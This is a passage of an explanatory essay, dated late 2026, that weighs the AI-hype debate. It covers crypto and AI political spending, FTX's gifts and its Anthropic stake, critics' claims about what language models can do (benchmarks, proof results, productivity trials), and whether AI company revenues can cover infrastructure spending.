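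After that it mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election, $4.8 million by Stan's figures, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in *Time*, found that the pro-AI committees had struggled to turn money into victories in the election as a whole.

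Fairshake also did badly, though its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 74 wins out of 74 where Fairshake backed a favourite, and 10 out of 18 in competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. Cryptocurrency committees spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Public anger at data centres cannot alone explain that result, because the money came from cryptocurrency. The election was also very good for Democrats, and the committees had put most of their money behind Republicans, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in another year.

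Some cryptocurrency money also went to supporters of AI regulation. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded a super PAC that focuses on regulating AI. It spent $977,000 on Manny Rutinel in a primary, and he went on to win a seat in Colorado, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

### FTX's gifts and its stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its members consider AI risk a top priority. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. By September it had committed about $160 million, only part of it for AI. The fund's staff resigned together on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned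 that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Some recipients had already been paid and might have to return the money. The administrators of a bankrupt company's estate, who collect money for its customers and creditors, can often reclaim gifts the company made before it failed, even from people who did nothing wrong.

| Recipient | What it received | What happened to the money |
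|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, a charity group that included the Centre for Effective Altruism | About $26.8 million from FTX in 2022 | It agreed to pay back the full amount |
| Alignment Research Center, a research group | $1.25 million from FTX's foundation | It said it would return the grant because the money morally belonged to customers and creditors |
| Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk | $6.5 million from FTX in 2022 | The estate asked a court in 2023 for power to demand its records |
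| Anthropic | $500 million in exchange for shares | It kept the cash, and the estate sold the shares |
| Future of Life Institute | Tokens from Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million on paper | It kept the gift and spent part of it on research grants |

Anthropic could keep the $500 million because it had given shares in return. FTX and Alameda acquired about 8 percent of the company in a funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. Amodei has since said that he saw warning signs in Bankman-Fried, gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

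The estate sold the stake in two parts in 2024. The first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares, raised $880 million. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government paid $500 million of this, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, paid almost $100 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. The remaining 15 million shares sold for $452 million, at $30 each, Bitcoinist reported. The two sales raised about $1.33 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried's companies had paid, and helped to repay FTX's customers.

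In November 2026, with Anthropic about to list on the stock market, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that the buyers could together gain $35 billion, roughly 26 times what the estate received. Bankman-Fried, though a fraudster, had made an excellent investment by the standard of what later buyers would pay.

### Vitalik Buterin's token gift

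Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made his gift in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke token, had sent him half of the total supply without his asking. He destroyed most of it and gave much of the rest away, some to Covid relief in India and some to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks.

The institute valued Buterin's gift at about $665 million in its tax filing. That figure may overstate what the tokens could be sold for, because large sales of a thinly traded token push its price down. Whatever cash the institute raised came from people buying a token with almost no practical use. But Buterin had not stolen the tokens, and the institute did not have to return the gift. It set up a $25 million grants programme and fellowships in Buterin's name for AI safety researchers. In March 2023 it also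 organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

### Does shared money discredit the claims?

Money can affect what the public hears without making anyone lie. A donor who fears AI can pay the salaries of researchers who already share that fear, which gets their view more attention than it would otherwise have had. Andreessen's money does the same for people who think AI needs little regulation. Readers can reasonably give less weight to how many people speak for either side, and check their claims more carefully.

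However, the source of the money does not show that the claims are false. Cryptocurrency fortunes have paid for campaigns to regulate AI both strictly and lightly. If such funding were enough to refute a position, it would refute both, even though they largely contradict each other.

Yudkowsky was warning about AI before Bitcoin existed, so cryptocurrency donors cannot have given him the idea. The Future Fund also offered to pay for arguments against its own estimates of the danger from AI. In September 2022 it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change those estimates in either direction, but it collapsed before it could judge the entries.

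The early-stage investors in Vanian's article preferred Web3 to AI shortly before Web3 crashed and AI took off. Their return to AI is weak evidence that AI works, because they chose so badly the last time. It is hardly evidence against AI either, unless their earlier move away from AI was evidence for it.

Some people have distrusted cryptocurrency and feared AI at the same time. Liron Shapira, an American entrepreneur, became known for attacking Web3. In July 2022 he publicised that Helium, a wireless network whose hotspot owners earned tokens, was making only about $6,500 a month from customers, though investors had put in $365 million. Breitman later used Helium as an example of an old business that had attached itself to cryptocurrency. Shapira now hosts *Doom Debates*, where he argues that AI may well wipe out humanity. By his own account, he has taken that danger seriously since reading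 Yudkowsky's work in the 2000s, long before cryptocurrency crashed.

Buterin is a less clear case, because he does not oppose cryptocurrency in general and most of his wealth comes from it. But he was giving money to Yudkowsky's research institute by 2018, long before AI was fashionable, and he has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10 percent. In January 2025 he proposed that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Shapira and Buterin are only two people, and both knew Yudkowsky's arguments early, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. But neither needed to sell AI to make a living, and Buterin's proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to promote it.

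## What current AI systems can and cannot do

Hype critics also make a technical argument that does not depend on who funds AI. They say that a large language model is autocomplete on a vast scale and does not understand what words mean, so it will keep making mistakes however large it grows. If they are right, AI companies are selling something far weaker than they claim, and AI risk advocates fear a machine that nobody knows how to build.

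### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known version of the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or written words, with meanings, and that a program that learns by predicting words receives only the forms. Nobody shows it a dog or tells it why a speaker mentioned one. They concluded that it can learn how words combine but not what the words mean.

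"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why a language model's output looks meaningful. Readers automatically form a picture of who wrote a text and what that person wanted to convey, even when no person wrote it, so they supply much of the sense themselves. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, with no reference to meaning. It calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means random.

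By 2021 language models had broken records on tests meant to measure understanding. But other researchers had found accidental clues in some of the questions, and when they removed the clues, they found that the models' success had depended on them. Bender and colleagues used these results as part of their evidence, and doubted that beating such tests brought anyone closer to a program that understands language. They also worried about how people treat fluent text. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew.

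The popular version of the parrot argument is harsher than the original. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, describes people who dismiss AI as "just a word guessing program", and she calls the parrot image poetic but misleading because it suggests that AI can only repeat its inputs. Bender and colleagues made a different claim, that nothing like comprehension guides a program as it stitches phrases together. Such a program can still produce sentences nobody has written before.

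### From predicting text to solving problems

People who reject this argument usually accept that the programs predict text, but dispute that they "just" predict it. Some text is very hard to predict without working something out. A program could memorise that "2 + 2 =" comes before "4", but there are too many sums of three-digit numbers for it to have seen them all. It will therefore predict better if training pushes its internal numbers towards a procedure for adding. Similarly, the surest way to predict the line in which a detective names the murderer is to follow the clues.

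After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a widely read essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that neural networks keep improving as they get larger. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Gwern admits expecting the benefits of size to tail off, as most people did, but the benefits continued. GPT-3 could do things nobody had separately designed it to do, such as arithmetic with three-digit numbers.

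Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) that people may reason in a similar way. In his theory, the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds more abstract ones on top, until some of them look like logic. He put a set of common-sense questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, against 63 percent for GPT-3. He tested only one child, and he rated his theory at close to 50-50. But the comparison was a fair answer to anyone who thought that silly mistakes prove the absence of thought, because five-year-olds make many of them and still grow up to reason.

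Since 2024, developers have also relied much more on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, for example, and ordinary software compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the code to see whether it works. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with other problems. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate, and the model can pick up habits that are rare in published text, such as trying an approach, finding that it fails and going back. In 2023, people who had tried GPT-4 on hard integrals complained that it gave up when its first ideas failed. One of them suspected this was because mathematicians throw away their scratch work before publishing.

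Training a model on whether its code runs weakens a premise of the 2021 argument, because the model is then learning from something besides the form of words. Bender could reply that "correct" is one more symbol to the program, and that nothing in this procedure gives it an intention to communicate. That may well be true, but her argument would then be about what understanding is, and it could no longer be used to predict what the program will fail to do.

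Mounk argues in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that if chatbots do in moments what took skilled people weeks, the world will change regardless of how chatbots do it. A programmer commenting on the essay objected that people learn very little by rote, and called the likeness between language models and brains "part of the hype". He may be right about brains, but Mounk's conclusion does not depend on whether language models resemble them.

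### Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, had completed incorrectly. When a prompt described adding one trophy to two others, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, rather than German. Marcus concluded that, after so much money and computing power had been used, it was time to consider other approaches. He has long favoured hybrids, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs that store facts and apply explicit rules.

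GPT-3 avoided many of those mistakes, so Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list that August. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half.

In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, Alexander described a "hype cycle" in AI. A company shows off a new model. Somebody, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they require real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and the critics find slightly harder tasks. Alexander tested the latest version of GPT-3 on prompts that earlier models had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly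 he marked them. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right and earned half a mark on a fifth.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus answered that he and Davis had picked the prompts as samples of broader weaknesses, such as difficulty reasoning about physical objects or keeping track of where things are. A newer model might get the samples right and still have the weaknesses. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many new failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many.

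Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran a more careful test by repeating their full set of about 80 examples, including those that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. On strict marking, its success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent, and it had got worse at some things. Asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Alexander could not have noticed this decline because he had tested only examples that GPT-3 had previously failed.

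Alexander's result also looked better than it was because GPT-3's answers varied from one run to the next. A model that had not improved at all would probably have passed some of the prompts it had failed before. But Davis and Marcus's sample was not neutral either. By their own account, they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had thrown out those that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly. Neither experiment measured how often GPT-3 was right in ordinary use.

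When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that it had answered all 15 of the prompts from Alexander's article correctly. Because Marcus and Alexander had both published the prompts online, people then argued about whether GPT-4 had seen them in training. One commenter reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the published articles mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them would not have helped much. Other people found new failures. GPT-4 could name the third digit of the third three-digit prime number, but it got the third letter of the third word of a sentence wrong. Some blamed the fact that such programs receive text as numbered fragments instead of letters.

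In the summer of 2023, Arkoudas examined GPT-4's answers to 21 new reasoning problems and concluded that the model could not reason (*GPT-4 Can't Reason*). Marcus had already said that GPT-4 made him more convinced that such models were an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI.

The argument over AI rarely has a fixed test, but a bet on image generators provided one. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to follow at least three of five awkward descriptions, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. It had to get each of the three right at least once in ten pictures. The best model of June 2022 failed all five, typically putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, but professional evaluators judged that the new pictures matched only one description. In January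 2024 two matched. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that in June 2025 ChatGPT got all five right on the first try, though it still failed on a longer description that included a raven, a key and a newspaper headline.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered the skill. When he asked the same model for a bear with three heads and a bicycle with no wheels, it drew two heads and one wheel. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He made the same distinction, between fixing one error and fixing a whole class of errors, when Casey Newton wrote about him in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*.

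Marcus is right that a model that passes a few famous prompts may have learned those prompts. But his examples cannot show that a weakness is permanent, because people can keep finding new failures in any imperfect model. One LessWrong commenter suggested a better test in 2023. If some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to write an exam of such problems that new models keep failing.

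### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are probably the best-known attempt at such an exam. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the original to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, does not publish the puzzles it uses for official scores, so a model cannot simply have memorised the answers.

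In July 2025, Marcus cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2 in arguing against Alexander, and he had a good case at the time. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent that May. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player must work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that at launch people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified these scores, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard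 setup the same month.

The standard figure is the fairer comparison with March, since the adapted setup gave OpenAI's model help the others did not have. Companies also work hard to do well on famous tests, so a high score may exaggerate how well a model would handle an unfamiliar problem at work. Even so, a rise from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months would be hard to explain if these systems could only rearrange what they have read.

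### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is a stricter test, because an open problem has no published solution to copy. Results in early 2026 were uneven. In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten questions from mathematicians' own research with their models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a mood of wonder among mathematicians by then, but Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026) concludes that AI was not about to replace them.

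The models did better over the next few months. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted by Willison (2026), announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. In May an OpenAI model overturned a nearly 80-year-old belief among mathematicians about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "clearly impressive" but advised readers to look at the fine print.

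Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right in the second round of First Proof, in June. The judges accepted a proof if a journal would have asked only for minor revisions, and some answers were borderline. According to Scientific American, the models were especially good at finding obscure references and persistently trying familiar techniques. In one case, the people who set the problem had thought of the winning strategy but found it too tedious to pursue. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than 50 years old, that summer after its users told it not to give up.

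Two results from the autumn of 2026 are stronger evidence, because a computer has checked their proofs line by line.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to determine whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. Faster methods were known, but their work still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis held that this was true of every possible method. OpenAI's AI found a method whose work grows more slowly than any exponential. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted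 simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input.

The other is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved it using a research system that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, confirmed in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

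A program called Lean checked both proofs. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, in which each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core program checks the steps and rejects the whole proof if any of them fails. Anyone can download the file and rerun the check, so nobody has to rely on what OpenAI or Anthropic says about its models. They do have to rely on the core program, which mathematicians have used on a huge number of theorems. An expert also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

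The public can't tell from a checked proof how often the model failed before it succeeded, and still depends on the companies for that information. Marcus complained in 2026 that nobody knew how many problems the companies had tried. OpenAI has since given a partial answer. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model made no progress on most of the problems, but progress on 372 would be extraordinary for anyone.

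### Programmers at work

Outside mathematics, it is harder to find out whether AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best trials, run for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers collected 246 real tasks from 16 programmers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

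Critics of AI hype quoted this result widely, and it was a sound experiment on the tools of early 2025. Its participants were experts working on code they knew very well, who probably had the least to gain from AI. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the earlier trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

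METR thought these figures understated the benefit of AI, because many participants no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants admitted to holding back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR decided to redesign it.

Even so, the programmers believed they were saving a fifth of their time when they were losing about as much. Enthusiastic accounts from people who use AI at work, like Wodtke's of the early web builders, are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, at least about time saved.

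### Where the models still do badly

Some of the most surprising failures of 2026 involve judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and an estimated 77 percent for a human. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have been barely better than chance. Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found two near chance and one below it. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3.

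Hands-on work was another weak area, at least in 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

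This result is awkward for some AI risk advocates as well as for AI companies, because a common warning is that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. But the models studied were more than a year old by December 2026, and current ones might help a novice more.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The way developers train models may help explain it. A computer can check a proof or a program in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of them. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, and until then even experts disagree about it. Developers can train a model on people's opinions instead, but then it learns to produce what people like, which does not always work.

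The two sides disagree most about what this implies. Marcus wrote in the same 2026 post that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on verifiable mathematics carries over to everything else. This is too strong because the models also got much better at the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are nothing like proofs. But a computer can score those games too. The TASTE results are what one would expect if Marcus were right, but one test of 92 pairs in one field cannot establish it.

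### Which of the critics' claims have survived

| Claim | In December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models cannot reason | Fair comment on many of GPT-4's answers, but wrong about later models |
| They can only recombine what they have read | Overturned, unless "recombine" covers proving open conjectures |
| The simple failures of 2020 to 2023 show what such systems will never do | Overturned for most of the published examples |
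| More data and computing power will not be enough without new ideas | Undecided, because developers also changed the training |
| Their output is unreliable | Still true, though they make far fewer silly mistakes |
| They have no access to meaning | None of these tests can settle it |
| People trust fluent text too readily | Still true |

The claim about new ideas matters most to Marcus. In a comment on Alexander's victory post at Astral Codex Ten, he said his position in 2022 had been that scaling up the training data alone would not cure invented facts and bad reasoning. Three years before that comment, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he put the chance that AI needed a fundamentally new approach at 90 percent. He said that making language models one component of a larger system with symbolic parts would count as such a shift.

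Some later developments support Marcus's view. The models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than the amount of training text, because their developers also trained them on checkable tasks and gave them tools. Lean is a symbolic program, and a language model that writes proofs for Lean to check is a hybrid much like the ones he recommended. But the language model still produces the proof, and Marcus had called such models inherently weak at understanding the world. Alexander expected language models to remain at the centre of progress, and so far they have.

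Marcus has not changed his mind about reliability, and in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) he argues that models may not improve fast enough to justify what companies are spending on them. No developer has built a language model that never makes things up, so the claim that errors cannot be removed entirely has not been refuted. But that claim matters less than it seemed to in 2021 wherever something else can catch the errors. It matters little to a mathematician if a model fails on nine problems out of ten, because the proof checker Lean rejects false proofs. A lawyer can look up every precedent a chatbot cites. Someone who asks a model which of two research projects to fund has no such check, and would do about as well choosing at random.

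## Users, revenue and whether AI is a bubble

Far more people use AI than ever used cryptocurrency, and most of those who pay for it do so to get something done. But their payments may not cover what AI companies and their suppliers are spending, and the critics have a much better case on this point.

### Who uses AI, and who used cryptocurrency

ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in December 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). By the spring of 2026, more than half of Americans were using a chatbot at least weekly, Piper wrote in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Use at work is less frequent. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. About a quarter of American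 businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent.

*Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2021*, based on the Federal Reserve's annual survey, reports that 12 percent of adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, at the height of the boom. Eleven percent had held it as an investment, while only 2 percent had used it to buy something or make a payment, and 1 percent had sent it to friends or family.

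These surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. Chatbots are also free to try, unlike bitcoin. But the gap is large. At the height of the boom, about one in fifty American adults paid for anything with cryptocurrency in a year, while about one in six employees now uses AI at work every day.

### What a count of users misses

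A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week and a programmer who runs several agents all day each count as one user. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, estimated in August 2026 that Anthropic might be earning more than OpenAI with about a twentieth of the users.

User counts also don't measure whether people benefit. Cornelli and colleagues estimated that the median user of cryptocurrency trading apps lost money. In METR's first trial, using AI slowed the programmers down.

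McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI may do little for the rest. Their employees may also spend the time they save on things that do not affect profit, or competition may force the companies to pass the savings on to customers. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

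The amount people pay for AI is better evidence of its value to them than the number of users. Piper pays $100 a month for Claude and says it is worth comfortably more than that to her. One of her readers replied that this hardly matters if society is spending far more on AI than it gets back. That is the right objection when judging whether AI is a bubble, and answering it requires the companies' accounts.

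### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) explains that most of this came from charges based on how much text the models process. Anthropic says more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months.

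Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mostly on the high price of computing power bought under short-term contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting rule for convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the lenders' right to its shares, and Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss.

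Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. They make sense only if revenue grows several times over.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its finances are known mainly from press reports. It had about $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025. cnyes' *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論* reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion and had a net loss of $38.5 billion that year. The article is a Chinese summary of an essay by Ed Zitron, a columnist who has long predicted a crash. The net loss is larger than the gap between revenue and spending, so some of it was probably an accounting charge like Anthropic's.

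OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forkast, which cites documents seen by Bloomberg. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* adds that OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue. OpenAI was paying to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free, and it had cut prices on two of its newest models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones.

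*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a more flattering figure, putting OpenAI's "run rate" in August at over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year. The same calculation for the second quarter gives only about $27 billion, so either business improved sharply over the summer or the choice of month makes a big difference. Even $27 billion is double OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have ever grown by over 100 percent a year.

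### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

Altman and Amodei have both suggested that each model earns back what it cost to develop. On their account, AI companies lose money in any given year because they are already paying for the next, more expensive model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of the research group Epoch AI tested this claim on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI's accounts do not separate its models, so the researchers counted all the company's sales in those four months.

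| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing power to serve users, including free ones | $4 billion |
| Staff, apart from research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

After paying for computing power, OpenAI had about $2 billion left, a margin of around 30 percent, compared with 60 to 80 percent at ordinary software companies. It spent nearly all of that on staff, marketing and offices, and it also owed Microsoft roughly a fifth of its revenue under an earlier deal.

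Even the full $2 billion would not have covered the $5 billion spent on research. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to recover that spending, but it had only four because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

Sevilla and colleagues admit that the research figure depends heavily on what counts as work on GPT-5. They started counting when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, which leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on. But some of the $5 billion also paid for knowledge that went into later models. They still think it "very possible" that AI companies will become profitable. Epoch AI discloses that it does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

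An earlier estimate of the same kind, by FutureSearch (2024), was too optimistic. It correctly expected the price and cost per token to fall, but newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of running the best models rose. The forecasters later admitted that their forecasting model did not account for this. Piper is also right that an answer of GPT-4's quality now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out. But many customers want the best answer available, which takes far more computing.

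The newest evidence is better for the companies. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 even after paying for research, although the profit lasted only one quarter. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 did not earn enough to cover its research costs.

### How much revenue the equipment needs

Whoever buys the chips faces the same race against time. The following example is illustrative. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, so that it has to recover $20 billion a year. If half of its revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, only the other half can pay for the equipment, and it needs $40 billion of revenue a year:

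revenue needed = (cost of equipment ÷ years it lasts) ÷ (1 − share of revenue spent on running costs)

| Equipment lasts | To recover each year | Revenue needed if running costs take half | Revenue needed if they take 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $20 billion | $40 billion | $29 billion |
| Three years | $33 billion | $67 billion | $48 billion |

These figures exclude the cost of borrowing. Interest of 6 percent on the full $100 billion would add $6 billion to annual costs and therefore $12 billion to the revenue needed.

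The lifetime of the chips matters so much because most of the money is spent on them. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A chip may still work after three years, but by then newer chips may do the same job so cheaply that nobody will pay much to use it.

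The real sums are several times larger than those in the example. Scherer writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that big technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Under the assumptions above, with half of revenue going to running costs, recovering that spending would require about $260 billion of revenue a year if the infrastructure lasts five years, or $433 billion if it lasts three. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in roughly $110 billion a year by the autumn.

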